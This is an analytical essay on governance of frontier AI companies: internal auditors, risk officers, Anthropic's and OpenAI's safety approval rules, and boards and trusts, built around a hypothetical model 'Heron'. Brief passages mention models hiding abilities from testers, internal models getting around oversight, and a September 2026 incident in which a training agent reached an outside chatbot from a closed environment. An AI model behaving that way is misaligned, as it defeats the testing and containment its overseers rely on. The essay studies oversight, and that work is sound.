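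An audit probably does more good for the next model than for Heron, because a research lead who expects someone to compare the settings afterwards has a reason not to shorten the test. For Heron, it would work better to have a default rule that a model has not passed a required test if anyone shortened it. The company would then have to hold Heron until somebody ran the full test or openly approved an exception.

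### The case for internal auditors

A second paper by Schuett, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), concentrates on the auditors. A model's developers often run the tests during training, and because they want to release the model, they may play down worrying results without realising it. Auditors could sit in on the discussion and question how the developers read the evidence. They could also ask why the company never tested for some dangers, or whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. If models learn to hide abilities from testers, auditors with enough technical skill could look for that too.

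Schuett also wants auditors to check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The frameworks he examined committed companies to pausing if safeguards were inadequate. Because a pause is expensive, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. They might follow every step of the framework and still reach that conclusion when it is wrong. Auditors who read only the paperwork could easily miss this, so Schuett suggests that they also attend meetings and interview staff.

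Schuett would also let internal auditors receive complaints from employees. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor could take the case to the board without revealing company secrets to the public. Schuett notes that this isn't a typical job for internal audit. It would have helped with Heron, though, because the engineer could have told somebody outside the chain of managers who decide on promotions.

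Schuett concedes that auditors would slow releases down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which might have added weeks or months. He argues that such delays can also be in a company's own interest, and points to the mistakes that Google's chatbot Bard made in a public demonstration. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value as its share price fell 9%. This argument is weaker for the risks that matter most here, because everyone could see Bard's mistakes, while investors can't react to a dangerous ability that the company has failed to find.

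Senior managers can also undermine auditors' independence by influencing them informally, even when the auditors formally report directly to the board. Schuett therefore wants outside auditors and independent testers as well. The last limit he discusses is that few people understand both frontier AI and auditing, and there is no established method for auditing AI safety tests. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing, but both will take time.

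### Designing an audit team

Gomez and colleagues make this proposal more practical. Their auditors could examine the model, the systems around it and the way the company makes decisions. For the model, they might check whether Heron's biological weapons test measures what it should. For the systems, they might look at who can use an unreleased model and whether anyone monitors it. For decision-making, they would ask whether the right people approved a release and had the right information.

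Audits of decision-making are the cheapest, since they need mostly interviews and documents, and their results stay valid the longest. They also bear most directly on the power to stop a release, because an auditor could find out whether the chief executive had ignored a required approval. But bad practice can go unnoticed behind good procedures. Gomez and colleagues recall that the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach, but had failed to fix known weaknesses that the attackers then used. Gomez and colleagues would therefore combine all three types of audit.

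The chief auditor would propose a plan each year for the board to approve, and the auditors would report their findings to the board and management. In the paper's example of a finding, a company has deleted records that it needed to investigate an incident. The auditors rate the problem as medium, explain the consequences and recommend keeping records of suspicious sessions for longer. Management then replies, and the report names who will fix the problem. The auditors can check later whether the fix has been made, but they can't make it themselves.

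A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or mix the two. Its own staff know the systems and can examine secret material without sending it outside the company. Outside auditors look more independent, but the company has to trust them with its secrets, and they may want to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists as needed. A company could move to this arrangement gradually. The British bank Monzo started with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018, then mixed the two, and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

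Auditors' access matters at least as much as who employs them. If they see only policies and procedures, they can judge whether the company's rules make sense on paper. To find out whether staff follow those rules, they need interviews and incident records. To check Heron's test, they need technical material such as the results and logs, and perhaps access to the model. Some of this is dangerous to share, especially the weights. Gomez and colleagues suggest time-limited access and secure rooms where nobody can copy anything. If a company still refuses, they want the auditors to state that their assurance is limited. Otherwise, a board could think the auditors had tested the model when they had only reviewed the rules.

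How often to audit is a harder problem. High-risk areas in most industries are audited about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, a yearly audit would cover about one release in three. They recommend extra reviews after serious incidents and automated checks of things like access records. More frequent audits would take more of the safety team's time, when that team may be trying to finish tests before a launch.

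Ben Robinson and James Ginns find in *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies* that AI companies manage risk in an ad hoc and fragmented way, according to *GPT-4o*, a chatbot's summary of the report on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. The companies have safety tests and scaling policies, but no overall structure connects them. Robinson and Ginns recommend the three lines of defense, with a central risk team under a chief risk officer and a channel for employees' concerns that is visible to the board. They also want each company to write down how much risk it is willing to accept. This could be the most useful of their suggestions for Heron, because the chief risk officer could cite a limit the board had agreed on months before a launch instead of relying on personal judgement.

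Schuett, Robinson and Ginns all doubt that voluntary action will be enough. Schuett expects that frontier AI will eventually need legal regulation, perhaps with a requirement for internal audit. Robinson and Ginns propose legally requiring companies to have risk offices and internal auditors, undergo yearly external audits, and publish an annual statement on how well their risk management works.

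### What went wrong in banks

Banks had three lines of defense before several of their worst scandals. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up in 2012 after banks rigged an important interest rate, concluded a year later that the arrangement had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibility was blurred, that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money, and that much of the work had become box-ticking.

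Davies and Zhivitskaya, two scholars of financial regulation whom Schuett quotes, write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". This could happen with Heron. The research lead could point out that the risk team raised no objection, the risk team could say it relied on the research lead's figures, and the auditors could say the test wasn't in their plan.

Schuett's design reduces this problem by making one executive responsible for the risks of research or product development, and the chief risk officer responsible for the process of managing them. That should help if the executive can't use the risk team's approval as an excuse. A board could make this clear by asking the executive to sign the release personally and list every departure from the required tests. The risk team's signature would then count as a second opinion, and the executive would still be responsible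 for the risks.

The objection that the three lines create a false sense of security is harder to answer. Schuett accepts that they failed to prevent past crises, but treats this as only weak evidence against them, since the banks may have applied them badly. That is fair, but if supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation, the arrangement is difficult to test. Having a chief risk officer and a respectable audit team might reassure an AI company's directors so much that they stop asking their own questions. If those staff never see the raw test results, the company would be better off if its directors knew that nobody was checking.

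Schuett summarises a 2015 paper on banks in which Arndorfer and Minto identify four weaknesses in the three lines of defense. The people who run the business often have financial reasons to take risks. Risk staff work too closely with them and may come to share their attitudes. Many risk staff lack the skills to challenge the business, and the value of internal audit depends on the knowledge of individual auditors. All four weaknesses could affect an AI company, where risk staff may own shares too.

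A bank can hire former traders to watch its traders. An AI company has fewer people to choose from, and those with more expertise may be less independent. A risk manager from a bank has no friends on the research team, but may not understand why the number of tries matters. A former developer of Heron would understand immediately, but might have to challenge recent close colleagues. Putting both on the same team seems sensible, as long as somebody senior listens to them.

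A further difficulty for AI companies is that safety researchers often help build what they judge. The team that designs Heron's safeguards may also be the best at breaking them, but any failure it found would be a failure of its own work. Schuett describes a partial answer, in which a separate team runs the final tests with questions the developers haven't seen. Gomez and colleagues add a rule from bank regulation that staff who move into internal audit should wait before auditing anything they recently helped design. Safety researchers can still build safeguards under both proposals, as long as someone else has the final word on whether the safeguards work, but a small company may not have enough people for that.

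Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line, made up of bank supervisors and external auditors who work closely with the internal auditors. In an AI company, an internal auditor who failed to persuade the board could then report a warning that management had suppressed to someone else. Davies and Zhivitskaya reply that more lines would be too complicated and that neither firms nor regulators want to change the structure. They consider the original three lines the most carefully worked-out system of risk management so far, though they also call its effectiveness untested. For AI companies, the number of lines probably matters less than whether the outsiders can see internal evidence and act on it.

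### Who has internal auditors for severe risks today

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have an internal audit function that covers severe risks from its models. The best recent survey of what companies have published, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), rates nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. It found no description of internal or external audit in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon have published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but the index doesn't cover either company.

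A company may have auditors that its framework doesn't mention, though those who check its accounts don't necessarily examine its tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Alphabet and Microsoft both have internal audit teams, but when Schuett looked at big technology companies in 2022, such teams often neglected the wider dangers of AI.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for regular independent audits of security once a model reaches its High capability level. These audits help protect the model from theft, but they don't check whether management handled a safety test properly. The index's finding on OpenAI comes from that framework, which dates from April 2025. OpenAI published its newer Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, days before the index stopped collecting evidence. That document has a separate section on who is responsible for managing risk.

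Meta describes an internal governance function that periodically reviews risk management and monitors whether product teams follow the rules. This resembles the second line more than internal audit. Anthropic has a team that tries to show how the company's methods for controlling models could fail, which could also be part of an auditor's job. Schuett knew of this team and still concluded that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks signatories to put someone in charge of this kind of assurance, so more companies may soon have to do so.

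Anthropic comes closest to a regular audit of its own safety rules. The Future of Life Institute reports that about once a year the company will hire outsiders to check whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review will not cover the quality of the outcome. If Heron's company had a similar review and had committed to ten tries per task, the reviewers could notice that the research lead had allowed only one, but they would not have to ask whether ten were enough.

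## What company documents let safety officers and advisory groups decide

Checking whether a company followed its safety procedures requires knowing who was supposed to decide. Anthropic requires a safety officer's approval alongside the chief executive's, while OpenAI's safety leaders only give advice on releases. OpenAI has proposed a veto for its head of safety, but only over training runs.

### How Anthropic approves a risk report

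Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers what Anthropic's models can do, how they behave, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The company must also explain in the report whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and why.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report. They then ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to approve any training or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,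 whose trustees can elect a majority of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards.

An employee who criticises the draft therefore has a right to be consulted. The chief executive and the officer can approve the report without changing it, but they must pass the criticism on to the directors and trustees.

Employees who can read the final report can also object to it. Anthropic promises to show the full text to at least 200 employees, less than 4% of the roughly 5,300 it had when it went public. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Before July, the policy entitled everyone with regular clearance to the full report. Anthropic narrowed the rule because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. The change is a reasonable precaution against leaks, but fewer people can now spot a mistake in a redacted passage.

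Risk reports and model releases follow separate schedules. Suppose Heron's company has the same policy, published a report in June and wants to launch Heron in August. The next report might not appear until December. The company would have to publish a separate analysis when it released Heron if it judged the model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it had already analysed in public. It could wait for the next report if it judged Heron a modest improvement. The policy sets out no approval steps for these separate analyses, so the safety officer's say over an August launch would depend mainly on the officer's general duties.

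Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only by its staff could pose much greater risks than those it has already analysed. This rule covers only the risks of sabotage by a model with dangerous goals and of AI research that runs largely without people. The regular reports must cover these models too, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic can leave a model it considers less worrying out of the reports until its public release.

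### What the Responsible Scaling Officer can do

The post dates from the first version of the policy in 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the latest rewrite by the research institute GovAI. Today the officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, oversees how the company carries out the policy, checks whether the work gets enough resources, and handles reports of violations. The officer proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it.

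Reviewing contracts may make it easier to delay a release for safety reasons. If the sales team promises a large customer access to Heron by September 1, a delay past that date could mean a penalty or a lost client. An officer who reads the contract before anyone signs it can ask for a clause that allows a safety delay. The policy lets the officer review such contracts but does not clearly give the officer the right to reject them.

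The duty to approve model decisions is the officer's strongest power, but its limits are unclear. Suppose the officer at Heron's company refuses on Friday to approve the Tuesday launch, and the chief executive wants to go ahead. Anthropic's policy most naturally reads as requiring both to agree, because they "make the ultimate determination" together and the chief executive has no stated power to sign alone. On that reading, the officer can block the launch. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement. It doesn't delay the launch, send the dispute to the board or give either of them a deciding vote.

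The officer, who has the power to interpret the policy, could also rule that a launch without both approvals would break it. The chief executive might then appoint a different officer. The policy doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the officer, how long they serve or what qualifications they need, and it doesn't name the current one. The chief executive could presumably replace the officer like any other senior employee, unless an unpublished rule prevents it.

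The policy also doesn't limit the officer's shareholding, so a cofounder with a billion-dollar stake could do the job. The officer's approval would be much more dependable if the policy barred any launch until both people had signed and required the board's consent to replace the officer.

The officer seems able to act alone in one situation. Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The officer's judgement is enough to establish the second condition, even if the chief executive disagrees. The trust can also request an outside review of any risk report.

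The reviewers then receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly, and they may disagree with the company's main conclusions. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. A critical review could embarrass Anthropic into restricting a model, but it wouldn't delay the original decision. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board's review and may require this later.

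### Reporting a broken rule

Under Anthropic's policy, the engineer who knew that Heron's research lead had cut the biological weapons test to one try per task could report this anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, fix the problem if it confirms the report, record its findings and protect the engineer from retaliation.

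In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) updated the detailed rules for these reports to let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This could help the engineer, who may not know whether shortening a test breaks any rule. Asking a question is also easier than making an accusation, especially about one's own boss.

The board receives a summary of all such reports every quarter, including those the company couldn't confirm. If the company confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. In Heron's case, a prompt warning could let the board stop the launch, while a quarterly summary might not arrive until two months after it. Management decides whether a report is confirmed and how serious it is, so it largely controls how soon the board hears.

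If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such requirement for reports about the chief executive, so an employee who thinks the chief executive is forcing a release that breaks the rules might have to report it to someone who works for the chief executive. Anthropic could easily improve the policy by extending the requirement to these reports. It does promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

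Anthropic has found and published some of its own lapses. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which a model gets several tries and testers count the best one. The omission resembles the shortcut in the Heron example, though nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic made it to meet a launch date.

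Anthropic considered the added risk minimal. It began to track such gaps systematically and lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush. The episode suggests that Anthropic is willing to check itself, but it is weaker evidence of the safety officer's authority, because Anthropic didn't describe anyone holding back a model over these lapses.

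### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is clearer than Anthropic's policy about who wins a disagreement. The Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends what kind of safeguards a model needs and how strong they should be. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, which sits above management, oversees the decisions.

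If Heron were an OpenAI model, the chief executive could release it on Tuesday against the group's advice to wait for the repair, without breaking this part of the framework. At Anthropic, it would at least be open to question whether the chief executive had the power to approve the same launch over the officer's objection.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adds a seemingly stricter rule that OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The company judges this using test results, safety margins, expert opinion and what it calls a "holistic judgment". The framework doesn't name the person who makes the judgement, and it refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for further detail on who approves a deployment.

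OpenAI's written reasons for accepting a risk must draw on the advisory group's recommendations and, where appropriate, on outside experts. A chief executive who ignored the group would still need a written case for the launch, but the framework doesn't expressly require the company to record that the group had recommended waiting. Anthropic requires internal criticism to go to the board, which gives its directors a better chance of learning about such an objection.

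How a company handles doubt can matter as much as who decides. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. This approach helps the advisers because Heron's head of product would have to show that the model was below the threshold, which is harder than pointing out that nobody had proved it was above.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) proposes removing leadership's ability to override the group. That would turn the group's advice into a veto, and would help most when the evidence is clear and the commercial pressure is strong, as with Heron. However, nobody could then correct the group if it were too cautious. Allowing only the board to overrule it would solve that without giving the decision back to the executive who wants to launch.

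The group's role could change soon. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What OpenAI added in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

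For internal use, this is a clear advance on the May framework, which covered internal models only in some cases and only for the risk that they would get around human oversight. OpenAI calls the move out of the sealed research environment a major change in risk. Once employees use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before that, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits and how easy it is to monitor. A safety review at this point lets someone object before the model can do much damage. But since the group only "may" check the decision, its members can't count on being asked.

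The group does have the final say on one matter, whether to make a safety incident public. Any OpenAI employee can propose disclosure, and the group decides if people disagree. An employee whose warning management ignored might use this process to make the problem public. But it applies only after something has gone wrong, so it wouldn't have helped anyone stop Heron in advance.

OpenAI has also built a central system called the Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researchers' own program has no stop function. If the Control Room breaks down, the models it controls stop too.

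People may take much longer than 35 seconds to give the order. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be closed. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster switch would probably have saved little of that time. Telling the person who answers the alert that they may stop the model before investigating would help more.

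### A veto over training runs

The clearest proposal to give a safety officer a veto is in OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning runs. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers should review the safety documents for each run, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

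Suppose that halfway through Heron's training, monitors detect the model searching for a way to access the internet. The research lead and the chief scientist think a small repair will be enough. The guidelines give every reviewer a veto, so the head of safety could still refuse to let the run continue, and the other two would have to change that reviewer's mind. Under a majority vote, the run would continue by two votes to one.

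The same head of safety would lose this veto once training ended. If testers found the weakness in Heron's biological weapons safeguards on the Friday before launch, the chief executive would decide whether to go ahead with the release. OpenAI may have focused on training because its agents caused several incidents during training in 2026. Still, a company that trusts its head of safety to stop a run worth many millions of dollars could reasonably trust them to stop a launch too.

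OpenAI had begun using the guidelines by late September and expected to revise them, so the veto could still change. Like any veto, it would also be weaker if the chief executive could override or replace a reviewer, or if a team could avoid review by describing a new phase of training as a minor experiment.

Two other proposals in the guidelines would make the veto less necessary. Managers in charge of a training run would be accountable for its safety case and incident response, and this would count in their performance reviews, giving them a personal reason to find problems early. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, which would close the gap in OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

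### Who leads safety at OpenAI

OpenAI would give the training veto to a particular post, so it matters who holds that post. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a company spokesperson identified Saachi Jain as head of safety. The research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, and the newspaper hasn't withdrawn its report. Neither disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. Constantin's main worry was that no single team could see all the subjects together any more.

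If all the leads do report to one person, that partly addresses the worry. Jain could compare the biological and cyber results and notice if risks that looked acceptable separately were unacceptable together. But a manager with many other duties has less time to do this than a team whose only job is to assess catastrophic risks. The change may also have left the rules out of date. The framework from May lists both a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness, and it isn't clear how Jain's post relates to either.

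Several of Jain's senior colleagues had just left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, among the recent departures. Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment, had also left. A new head of safety might be just as willing to oppose the chief executive, but would have had less time to win allies and build a reputation for being right.

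### Other companies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit METR, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Several of the other companies published rules in 2025 that left the final decision to senior managers. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision on a deployment. Under Amazon's framework from the same month, senior leadership made the go/no-go decision after testers had reported any dangerous result to the head of model development, the chief security officer and a lawyer. At Meta, a "leadership team" could approve a release, ask for more tests or demand stronger safeguards, but the framework didn't identify the team's members.

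Google DeepMind relied more on committees. Under its February 2025 framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council were to approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Because their approval was required, they could refuse it rather than only give advice. But the framework listed several committees as examples and didn't specify which would make the final decision. xAI's August 2025 rules made individual employees responsible for particular risks and appear not to have named any body that approves releases.

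In the 2025 versions of these documents, none of the five companies gave a named safety officer an explicit veto over a release. Those versions are more than a year old, and later ones may assign the decisions differently.

### The rights side by side

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares approval authority, but there is no rule for resolving a disagreement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the right to be consulted on releases. OpenAI's head of safety would get an explicit veto under the September guidelines, but only over training.

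| | Anthropic: risk reports | OpenAI: releases | OpenAI: training runs, under the September guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The company's experts | Safety staff, sometimes with outside testers | The managers of the run are accountable for the safety case |
| Who is consulted | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, and sometimes outside experts | Senior reviewers, who can also refuse |
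| Who approves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designate | A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, among others |
| Who can veto, below board level | Nobody explicitly, though the officer may be able to withhold approval | Nobody | Each reviewer |
| What the company records | The report, the decision and the internal criticism | A written reason for accepting the risk | The safety case |
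| Whether it covers internal use | Yes, for models with much greater risks of certain kinds | Partly in the May framework; the November process adds a safety review | No, it covers training |

A safety officer without a veto can still threaten to resign, and the threat carries more weight when colleagues might follow. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused some of its work in August. That may well be true, but it's hard to check because nobody knows who would have left. Officers can also resign only once, and a chief executive willing to lose them can then choose a more agreeable successor.

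## Boards, trusts and foundations above the chief executive

The board of directors can settle a disagreement between a safety officer and the chief executive about a release. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board but has little direct say over any particular model. At OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company beneath it and has a committee that can halt a release, but most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

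### What the law lets directors do

A board can normally dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman this way in November 2023, though he returned four days later. A board doesn't need a special right to stop a release, because Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Heron's company, puts the board in charge of the whole business. If the directors of Heron's company learned of the dispute and met in time, they could vote to hold the model back. A chief executive who launched it anyway would risk being dismissed the next day.

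Suppose the directors delay Heron for three months, the shareholders lose $25 billion, and one shareholder sues. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. The shareholder has to disprove at least one of these before a judge will consider whether the delay was wise. Directors who had read the test results and had no money in the rival would probably win.

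Directors of a public benefit corporation have even more freedom. They must balance profit against other interests, and under Delaware's statute their decision is sufficient if it is informed, disinterested and one that a sensible person could approve. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest. The same rule also protects directors who weigh the danger and release Heron on time.

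Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. They need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, about 20,600 shares would have been enough. A fund worried about AI could easily afford that many, but winning the suit would be much harder. People harmed by a model can't sue under this law unless they own enough shares.

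When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it said it was doing so because only shareholders could remove or sue the directors, and it wanted some directors to answer to somebody else.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 left it with five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes and their voting rights.

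| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the cofounders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the cofounders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven cofounders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
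| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' share elects the other three directors. It keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues, and the founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares without losing control of the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Unlike the trust's share, which has no end date, the founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

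Once the founders' share has gone, the directors will be divided into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This should protect a cautious board from impatient investors, but it could also make a careless board harder to replace.

The trust has four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but shortly before the share sale its directors held only three of the six filled seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blogger called loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, held the common shareholders' seats, and Yasmin Razavi held one for investors. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

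The board had six directors, so a vote could end in a tie, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break the tie. If Heron's company had had the same board, and the trust's three directors had voted to wait while the other three voted to launch, the chief executive would have launched the model. A fourth trust director voting to wait would have stopped the launch.

Sharma reports that under the new charter, one of the trust's seats has additional approval requirements, which may further limit the trust. If that approval comes from outside the trust, the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

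The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Sharma describes its job as helping to oversee the safety and security of models and mentions no veto. The committee could still be a useful place to take a warning, partly because Narasimhan should be used to holding products back until test results are in.

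Daniela Amodei, a senior manager at Anthropic, chairs its board and sits on the nominating committee. At most listed companies that committee has only independent members, but Nasdaq exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Though the trust is an unusual safeguard against management, its power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption and so allows her to serve.

### From choosing directors to stopping a release

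Suppose the trustees learn on Friday that Heron's safeguards have failed a test. They can call the directors they elected and urge them to delay the release. If the directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others, who could then order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would have to do all of this before Tuesday, including finding people willing to join a board during a dispute, and Kreps's seat stayed empty for more than four months when there was no urgency to fill it.

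Anthropic designed the trust to work slowly. In 2023, the company wrote that it expected the board to make the most important decisions about AI and the trust to stay mostly out of daily business and ordinary commercial strategy. The trust was meant to ensure leaders had reasons to test models carefully instead of trying to be first to market. Directors who know the trust can remove them may be more careful from the start, so it may never need to remove anyone.

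This is a reasonable defence of the design, but as long as the company behaved well, outsiders could hardly tell a trust with great influence from one with none. Even if its influence were real, the trust would be poorly suited to stopping a release in an emergency.

Anthropic's trust has a direct say only when a risk report relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, because the report then needs the trust's approval as well as the board's. The trustees can refuse, and the chief executive can't sign in their place. The Swiss magazine Bilanz, in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, and this approval requirement is the clearest published example.

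Management strongly influences when the rule applies, because its experts draft the report. If they argue that Heron's safeguards are good enough and mention the rival only in passing, the trust will normally receive the report after it has been approved. Sharma also asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds. A simple solution would be to let the trustees decide whether a report relies on marginal risk.

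The trust must also receive advance notice of certain major actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. On the ladder of decision rights, this notice counts as information. It gives the trustees time to lobby their directors before the company does something it can't undo, but neither example covers an ordinary product launch.

### Who chooses the trustees, and what they can find out

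Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors, each for a one-year term. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain that the trustees must still consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. The three lawyers helped to design the trust, so they know its terms well but are hardly neutral about it.

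The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

The second worry has weakened, because only one of the original five trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026. But a group that picks its own successors can keep choosing people with similar views, especially if it has to consult the chief executive about them first. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate each other often, but such terms would also let the majority remove an awkward colleague within a year.

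Unlike almost everyone else with power at Anthropic, the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they would lose no money if a delay to Heron cut the share price.

The trustees' expertise is easier to question. Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Shah runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve. The newest trustee, Chris Stubbs, is a physicist who also advises the US government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported the appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was vacant.

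A trustee doesn't need to understand reinforcement learning to judge whether a director is honest and willing to oppose the chief executive. Bernanke has probably had more practice at making unpopular decisions than most AI researchers. But when the trust has to approve a risk report, at least one trustee should be able to tell whether the tests were adequate. The trust could hire experts, since its agreement with Anthropic covers resources as well as information.

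Under that agreement, the trustees can request anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding work clearly out of proportion to its benefit. These exceptions are sensible, and the trustees' right is much broader than any an ordinary shareholder has.

Requesting information helps the trustees only if they know what to ask for. A summary of Heron's shortened biological weapons test would give them no reason to request the logs. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and leadership, so the trustees have some regular contact with the company, but mostly with the people whose work they are supposed to judge. An internal auditor who reported to the trust as well as the board would give them another source of information.

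### Who can change the trust or enforce it

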